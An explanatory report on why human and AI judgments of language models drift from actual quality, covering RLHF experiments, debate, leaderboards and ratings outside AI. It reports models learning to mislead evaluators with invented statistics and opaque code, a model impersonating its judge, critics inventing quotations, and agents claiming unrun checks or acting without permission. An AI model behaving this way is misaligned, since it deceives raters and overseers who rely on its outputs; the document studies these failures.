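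The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which version of the model had written them.

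| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they rose because the wrong answers had become more convincing, not merely because training had fixed the obvious mistakes. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They don't seem to have made less effort, since they used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on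 programs written after training than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540).

After training, the models supported wrong answers with invented statistics that evaluators found more believable than what the earlier versions made up. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. Wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

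The programming task also shows that a stand-in for evaluators can closely match their verdicts without matching the truth. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with an evaluator's verdict, at 0.49.

In the simple model of shared bias and individual noise, these figures imply that quality accounts for about 24% of the variation in one evaluator's verdicts (0.49²), shared bias for 39% (0.63 − 0.24) and individual noise for the remaining 37%. Even the average verdict of an unlimited number of evaluators would have a correlation of only about 0.62 with correctness. These estimates are rough because the model wasn't built for right-or-wrong answers, but they suggest that shared bias mattered more than individual noise.

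To check that the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On the questions about passages, training had rewarded the right choice but not a good argument for it, and many evaluators answered that they were unsure. A developer who chose models by their gains in approval would have picked the ones that had learnt to mislead people over the ones trained on correctness.

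Another way to catch hidden mistakes is to look for signs of them in a model's internal activity. One such method had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that such a failure doesn't prove there is no internal sign, since the method may not carry over from one kind of deception to another.

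### How much depends on the set-up

An ordinary reader would need roughly 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so the three-minute limit allowed only skimming. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so careful readers could see these mistakes. Wen and colleagues didn't try other limits. The false positive rates would probably have been lower with half an hour per question, but many real raters don't spend even three minutes.

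In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more serious problem in the experiment's code. They found that the reward models for the passage task never received the passages. A reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not identify a correct one. The model in training received only a short extract, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. That model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive.

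The researchers then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they went back to the short extracts, Llama 3.1 did little better than guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell during training.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many companies also cut long texts and that real raters can't check a long article for every answer. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because a reward model trained on the choices of raters who never open the source may miss much the same errors as one that sees only part of it. But the experiment is a poor guide to how much harm RLHF does when the reward model can read the source. Chandna and colleagues didn't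 rerun the human study, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

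A stronger model can also learn to fool its judge, at least when the judge is another AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite deciding which solutions were correct. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Remarks impersonating the judge appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

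Both this result and the 72% accuracy with full passages make sense if a model learns to answer correctly while that is the easier way to win approval, and learns to mislead once the remaining problems are too hard. If so, Llama 3.1 might also have started to mislead its judge with longer training, but nobody has tested that.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in chatbots that give advice. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of shopping questions, replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

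### More time, more expertise or a written critique

The most direct remedy is to give evaluators more time. People who could read the text answered 89% of a hard set of QuALITY questions correctly, according to a figure cited in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes and misjudged more than 40% of answers even before the model was trained with RLHF. The two groups had different questions and tasks, so time does not explain the whole gap. Longer evaluation also costs more, and it doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake.

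Some expertise isn't enough to judge these answers reliably either. The students who judged the programs all knew Python, but 90% of them made more errors judging the model's programs after it was trained with RLHF than before.

An evaluator with little time may do better if someone points out where to look. Earlier studies found that critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the models sometimes invented flaws. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured the effect of critiques on AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for it. In some trials, a critic running on the same model also argued for or against the solution. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

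In three of the five model pairings, the critic reduced the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference, so a developer could save money by asking for a single critique.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the solutions less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. A judge who is right 70% of the time will become less accurate by deferring to a critic who is right 65% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first test whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. This rule is plausible, but five pairings are too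 few to establish it.

### Debate between models

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, where one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate should help if a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

Khan and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't, and software marked quotations as genuine when they matched the text. Human judges chose correctly between two answers 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

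The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by using best-of-n sampling to pick the argument that another model expected the judge to prefer. This made the AI judge less accurate when a single adviser argued unopposed, but more accurate in debates, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

These debates gave judges evidence they would not otherwise have had. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

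Later experiments without a hidden text found smaller gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half the participants started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy had no significant effect. There were only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

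Combining several people's answers after a debate, with more weight on confident answers, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further, possibly because people who talk to one another come to share the same mistakes.

In the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, but that of a much smaller AI model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model could therefore lose the benefit of debate or even make the verdicts worse.

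Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. They trained the same Gemini model to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. It then stayed close to its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

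The critic also learnt to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to acknowledge correct solutions made no difference, because the reward trained it to attack them anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic offset some of the damage. These experiments all used maths problems with definite answers, and debate may work less well where a plausible argument is harder to refute.

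### Waiting for the consequences

People sometimes rate an answer before they can discover its mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may rate the answer highly at first and poorly after the television arrives.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on both kinds of rating. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and gave the ratings. The researchers scored each customer's outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a feature the customer needed. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8.

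When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the simulated customer instead saw a simulated outcome before giving a rating, both satisfaction and the score rose, and the score ended above zero. In a case where no television on offer had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on later ratings said that none did. Liang and colleagues also report that real people made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on later ratings.

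The method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by overselling the product. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to raise false hopes, as long as its outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. But the training used small models and simulated customers, and whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate. A simulation can reveal only the consequences that its software can work out, so if the software can't detect a program's security flaw or predict that a career will disappoint, the rater won't find out either. Real consequences would reveal these problems, but perhaps only years after the developer needed the rating.

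## AI leaderboards ranked by human votes

Public leaderboards rank AI systems by votes that people cast soon after reading an answer, usually long before they could discover its consequences. The best known is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says Arena's rankings influence the press, the AI industry and academic research.

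### From a prompt to a rating

A battle on Arena starts when a visitor types a question or request. Arena then chooses two AI models, which answer side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. They can pick either answer, call a tie or reject both by clicking "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, on the same scale as chess ratings. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed Arena's method in its own experiment, counting a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. If two models meet 1,000 times and A gets 450 votes, B gets 350, 100 are ties and 100 are "both are bad", A scores 550 out of 1,000, which corresponds to a rating lead of 35 points.

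These ratings only compare models with each other. Two excellent models could produce the same record of votes as two terrible ones, so a rating doesn't show whether a model is good enough to use.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, note that arena rankings measure preference and don't directly measure accuracy or technical ability. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, describes its own ranking the same way.

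### How closely votes follow test results

Zilinskas and Benavent's team studied 137,293 French-language votes on Compar:IA, covering 116 models. For 38 of these models, the ranking from votes had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.75 across 32 models. Correlations with five other benchmarks ranged from 0.38 to 0.70, with only 10 to 17 models each.

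A rank correlation of 0.72 means that the votes and the index put roughly three in four pairs of models in the same order. Perfect agreement would be surprising even if voters never made a mistake, because benchmarks contain errors and people ask for many things that a science exam doesn't test.

Huang and colleagues found a similar figure for models trained by AI agents. They gave ten agents the same unfinished language model from NVIDIA and six days to train it into a useful assistant. They tested the ten resulting models on benchmarks and had people compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Progress on 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with the models' ratings from these votes.

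Individual benchmarks varied much more. WildBench, where an AI judge rates answers to ordinary requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, while AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, had a correlation of 0.10. With only ten models, any correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between these two is large.

The WildBench result shows that an AI judge can rank models much as people do. It is weaker evidence that people rank them correctly, because the judge's rankings may depend on the same features of an answer that people like. AI judges also have their own biases. Arena reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that they choose their own responses 70% more often than people do.

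The model with the best score on the AIME mathematics test came eighth of ten in the human ratings, but the voters weren't necessarily wrong. It scored 66.7%, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's own finished version with its reasoning mode off, but it had learnt to reason at great length before answering. In 8.6% of its answers in the arena, the reasoning used up the whole length limit, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Someone who wanted a quick explanation had good reason to prefer another model.

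### Why a crowd of poor judges can rank models well

A ranking can be accurate even if many of the votes behind it are mistaken. If model A answers 80% of questions correctly, model B answers 60%, and their errors are independent, only A is right in 32% of battles and only B in 12%. If voters pick the right answer 60% of the time in those battles and choose at random in the rest, A wins 0.32 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.5, or 52% of the votes.

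That lead is small, but 10,000 votes are enough to put A first almost every time, so a developer who reads the ranking will learn which model is more accurate. A visitor who trusts a single vote will often end up with a wrong answer, because voters choose the wrong one in 40% of the battles where only one answer is right.

The small lead also makes the ranking vulnerable. If B's answers look more polished and voters' slight shared taste for polish wins it an extra three votes in every hundred, A's share falls to 49% and B comes first, despite A's 20-point lead in accuracy. Collecting more votes only makes that order more certain.

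In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected users' votes on AI models that search the web and had three experts judge a sample of 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

If voters and experts made mistakes independently and equally often, each group would be right about 80% of the time. The sample is small, though, and the figure would be lower if the two groups shared mistakes. Some disagreements may not be mistakes, because the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted, while an expert has to guess.

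### Bold text, length and vocabulary

Zilinskas and colleagues measured the formatting, length and language of answers on Compar:IA. They then estimated how each feature was related to winning votes, controlling for the other features and for which model wrote each answer.

Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise its chance in an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.6%. For vocabulary, measured by the number of different words in each stretch of about 50, the odds were 16.8% higher, which would raise the chance to 53.9%. Extra length raised the odds by 8.3%.

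These figures depend on which other features the calculation accounts for, because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. For the same votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% before the researchers accounted for length and language. A varied vocabulary may also reflect something else, such as the technical terms that a precise answer needs.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Always picking the longer answer matched only about 60% of the older Arena votes that Frick and colleagues used to test reward models. The difference may be due to the models as much as the voters. The lowest-rated model in Huang and colleagues' first round gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens, which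 is often too short to be useful.

Length seems to matter most when answers are short. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This pattern makes more sense if voters want complete answers than if they simply like long ones, because a simple liking for length would have no obvious reason to fade once an answer passed the average length.

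### How style control works

Arena tries to remove the effect of presentation with *style control*, which has been the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025. The method adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γd))).

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates γ and the scores together. If there are several style features, such as length and the number of headings, each has its own d and γ.

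Arena divides the difference in length between the two answers by their total length, so 300 tokens against 100 counts the same as 600 against 200. It then measures these differences in standard deviations. In the figures Arena published in 2024, the coefficient γ was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for lists, headings or bold text.

With those figures, if two models are equally good but one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning. A model whose answers are always that much longer would lead an equally good model by 43 rating points, and style control would remove that lead.

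Style control can change which model appears to have won. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, NVIDIA's own finished model was rated 1,182 and the best agent-trained model 1,161. With style control, their ratings were nearly equal, at 1,094 and 1,095. Both results use the same votes, so whether the AI agent matched NVIDIA's engineers depends on whether longer, more formatted answers deserve credit.

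Adjusting Compar:IA's rankings for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. In July 2026, turning on the live leaderboard's own version of style control had a similar effect, moving GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

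If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability. The table gives the rank correlations that Zilinskas and colleagues found.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
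| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six, but each of these changes could be due to chance. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium had no matching scores on the Epoch index, so the comparison can't show whether the largest changes on the live leaderboard were improvements. It also doesn't support the idea that style control generally brings a vote-based ranking closer to ability.

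### Is style a bias or part of quality?

Two explanations fit these results. Voters might prefer bold text and headings whatever the answer contains, in which case style control removes a bias. Or better models might also organise their answers better, in which case style control removes some of their real advantage. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which fits both explanations.

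Comparing answers from the same model doesn't solve the problem. A model may write a long, well-organised answer when it has a lot of relevant information and a short, plain one when it doesn't. The formatted answers would then win more often even if no voter cared about formatting.

A better test would randomly assign people to see the same words with or without bold text. Any difference in votes would then have to come from the formatting, but the test would not show whether the formatting had helped the reader. If bold text makes the dose of a medicine easier to find, voters are right to prefer it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies in which devices such as headings and emphasis, on average, helped people remember and apply what they had learnt.

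People's votes also depended less on bold text in longer conversations. In the full calculation, extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Voters may rely on formatting until they have better evidence. But people chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have had different questions or tastes from the start.

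Web citations allow a clearer test, because a researcher can check whether the cited page supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to check the citations in about 800 conversations. In their statistical model of the votes, a coefficient of zero would mean no link with winning. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones, which neither supported nor contradicted it, had 0.27. Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking whether the pages supported the claims.

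This evidence is also correlational, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. But an irrelevant citation does not support the claim beside it, so it is hard to argue that it deserves nearly as much credit as one that does. The number of citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. A model could therefore gain votes by adding sources that only look relevant, and readers of the leaderboard would not notice.

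### Voters whose standards rise

Votes can also change even if the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only battles between fixed model versions, such as GPT-4-0613, and compared votes on the same pair over time.

On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". For a given pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

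The models' order was much more stable. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. This share fell during the first months of the study, when there were few votes, but had no trend in 2024, even as voters became much more likely to reject both answers.

The rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy English questions, so harder questions do not fully explain it. It also did not come only from new visitors with higher standards, because individual people who voted over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Voters are identified by network address, so a few may be several people sharing a connection.

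Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as AI improved. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would have had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The votes can't show whether people raised their standards or just became better at spotting flaws.

A company that keeps a model unchanged could therefore see its ratings fall and conclude that something had broken. Chen and colleagues show how to correct for this with *frozen reference models*, which stay the same while voters change. If, over the same months, "both are bad" votes rise by 8 points for the company's model and by 7 points for pairs of frozen models, the company should attribute only 1 point to its own model.

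For each of 18 fixed models, a test of the method estimated how voters had changed using only pairs that didn't include that model. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for these models from 1.40 points to 0.19. It works because the change in voters' standards affected nearly all the models in much the same way.

A developer who trains on ratings such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" faces the same problem, since an answer that people accepted in 2023 might have failed in 2024. Comparisons between two answers are safer, but rating gaps can still shrink when the models haven't changed, because a vote that doesn't pick a winner counts as half a win for each model. If the stronger model keeps winning two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, but such votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, its lead drops from about 75 points to 58.

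### Testing many models and publishing one

Arena lets companies test models under code names before release. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Arena didn't require companies to publish every version's score, so a company could test many and release the one that did best.

Submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score raises ratings even if the versions are identical, because each rating depends partly on which voters the model happens to get. Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model, and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points above the model's true rating on average. A company that submits an equally good model only once will usually look worse.

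Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team included people from Cohere, which makes these models and competes with the companies the team criticised.

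In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the identical models' margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the difference in their ratings. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this chance variation. LMArena also said that any company may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models. Even when applied equally, this rule favors a company that can afford to develop 27 versions.

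Any advantage from luck should fade as a released model collects new votes. But if the versions really differ, the company has chosen the one that voters like best, and that advantage will last. Some of the gain will be in quality and some in whatever else voters like, as when voters' verdicts are used to choose the best of many answers.

Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

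Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires companies to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This prevents a company from advertising one model's score while selling another, but the company can still test many versions and choose which to release. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once.

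### Training on the votes

Companies can also use Arena's data to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 29.7%. The differences came partly from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka.

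Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data might help by training versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks. This suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the kind of question and judgment found on Arena, although learning from real users' questions can make a model more useful to those users.

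Huang and colleagues had their ten AI agents learn directly from votes. After the first round of voting, each agent received the questions, both answers and the votes from between 213 and 276 battles involving its own model. The agents then had three more days to improve their models before a second round. NVIDIA's finished model took part in both rounds unchanged, as a common reference.

Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's model, even with style control. But changes in the models' ratings were not clearly related to changes in their benchmark scores (correlation −0.19). One model's rating from voters rose, but its benchmark scores fell, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required.

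The model that gained the most had ranked last in the first round. Its gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since a 61-token answer leaves out a lot. Another model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, so the agents weren't simply learning to write more. With only ten models and a few hundred votes for each, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better quality.

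### Ranking on more than votes

Arena began adding other measures in 2026. In July it introduced a factuality ranking, which combines votes with checks on whether the claims in an answer are true. According to *Factuality in the Arena*, Arena has labelled more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. The factuality adjustment is off unless a visitor turns it on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains. When it is on, factuality has a default weight of 25%.

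The votes can't determine whether 25% is the right weight. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Arena defines a claim as true if it is true according to credible sources on the internet, which would suit people who wanted sources better than those who wanted unpopular views.

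Another addition, AutoEval, ranks new models before people have voted on them. A new model answers prompts from real battles, and a reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer each answer to a rival's. Arena then puts these estimates into its usual ranking formula. An AutoEval score is a forecast of how people would vote. It saves time, but it can't correct the voters' mistakes, and the reward model can add its own.

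Arena ranks agents, which use software to carry out tasks, by comparing how sessions turn out with different models instead of by pairwise votes. This leaderboard, *Agent Arena*, had ranked 49 models on 1,793,983 sessions by 13 August 2026 (Arena, 2026). It uses signals such as task success, recovery from errors and what users say about the work. Some of these signals are still users' judgments, and a user who thanks the agent may not have noticed a mistake. Others, such as the record of a failed command, don't depend on what the user noticed.

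In October, Arena announced an Alignment Index in its *Product Changelog*. The index measures how often agents act without permission, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work that they haven't. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, and Arena reports that even the leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. A user who is told that the checks passed has good reason to approve the work, but someone who reads the session record can find that the agent never ran them.

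## Ratings and outcomes outside AI

An AI agent's session record shows what the agent did, whether or not the user noticed, so it can be compared with the user's judgment. Researchers have also used independent records to check shoppers' star ratings, students' ratings of their teachers, patients' satisfaction with their care and scientists' reviews of one another's papers. They often report large gaps, but some of the best-known figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

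### Star ratings and product tests

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, buys and tests products. *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared its scores with Amazon's average ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, to find out whether shoppers reach the same conclusions. Most people want the same thing from these products, so differences in taste should matter little.

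The product with the higher average rating in a pair did better in tests 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). If ratings and test scores are both normally distributed, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Votes on AI models agree with a broad index of benchmarks on roughly three in four pairs, though the models on a leaderboard probably differ more in ability than bike helmets, for example, do in safety.

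Low (2016) reports that in about a third of the categories, products with better test scores tended to have lower ratings. This doesn't show that ratings were misleading in those categories, because the average category had fewer than 11 products. Even if the true correlation were 0.22 everywhere, the observed correlation would be negative by chance in more than a quarter of them.

Some of the gap between ratings and tests is noise, since many averages came from only a few ratings. The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews* notes that ratings matched the tests better when more people had rated a product. Shoppers trust an average just as much when it comes from a handful of people. But more ratings wouldn't remove a bias that shoppers share. Expensive products and premium brands had higher ratings than their test scores justified, which could reflect such a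 bias or qualities that Consumer Reports doesn't test.

Resale prices can be used to check ratings without relying on Consumer Reports' choice of tests, because reliable products should keep more of their value. Amazon's ratings didn't predict resale prices, and The Fiscal Times reports that they did worse than Consumer Reports scores. But resale prices are also partly judgments, since they depend on what the next buyer thinks of the product.

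The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three replies. In *Imperfect Progress*, Itamar Simonson objected that user reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, that only a small minority of shoppers use Consumer Reports, and that the conclusions were overstated. Russell Winer and Peter Fader called the results neither insightful nor important, and Robert Kozinets pointed out that the results covered little of a consumer's experience. In *Star wars* (2016), De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein accepted Kozinets's point but rejected the other criticisms. They maintained that objective performance matters and that people trust average ratings far too much when judging it.

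Simonson's objection is about whether shoppers are better off with ratings than without them, which a comparison with laboratory tests can't settle. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) tested this in a large online experiment, reported in *Beyond the Stars*. When everyone agreed which product was better, ratings helped by steering buyers towards it. When tastes differed, ordinary ratings didn't help people find a product that suited them, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did. So even ratings that match laboratory tests poorly may be worth having, and they should help most with products like smoke alarms.

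*Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) repeated the comparison using ratings from Stiftung Warentest, a German testing organisation. TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?* reports that, across 1,322 electronic products in 224 categories, the test winner also had the best Amazon rating in only 69. With about six products per category, picking at random would find the winner in about 38 categories, or somewhat more if the categories varied in size. Choosing by stars therefore probably beats chance but misses the winner more than two-thirds of the time.

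Ratings also matched test results less closely for products that had been on sale longer, and for the oldest products there was no demonstrable link between the two. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because older products have had more time to collect ratings. Their early ratings may reflect what shoppers expected years ago, before better products came out. Voters on AI leaderboards have also become harder to please.

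Expectations also depend on price. University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) describes six studies of products such as power banks and projectors, run by a team that included Ying Zeng. People judged expensive items more harshly, and others who read the ratings didn't allow for this, so they underestimated those items. This effect could coexist with the finding that expensive products get higher ratings than they deserve, though the two seem to conflict. A costly product might gain from its brand and lose from the high expectations that come with its price. Either effect could be larger, so a shopper can't correct a product's rating from its price alone.

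### Student ratings and learning

Universities use student ratings to decide whom to hire and promote, often on the assumption that students learn more from highly rated teachers. Researchers usually test this assumption with courses split into several sections, where each section has its own teacher but all students take the same final exam. If the assumption is right, sections that rate their teachers higher should also get higher average exam marks.

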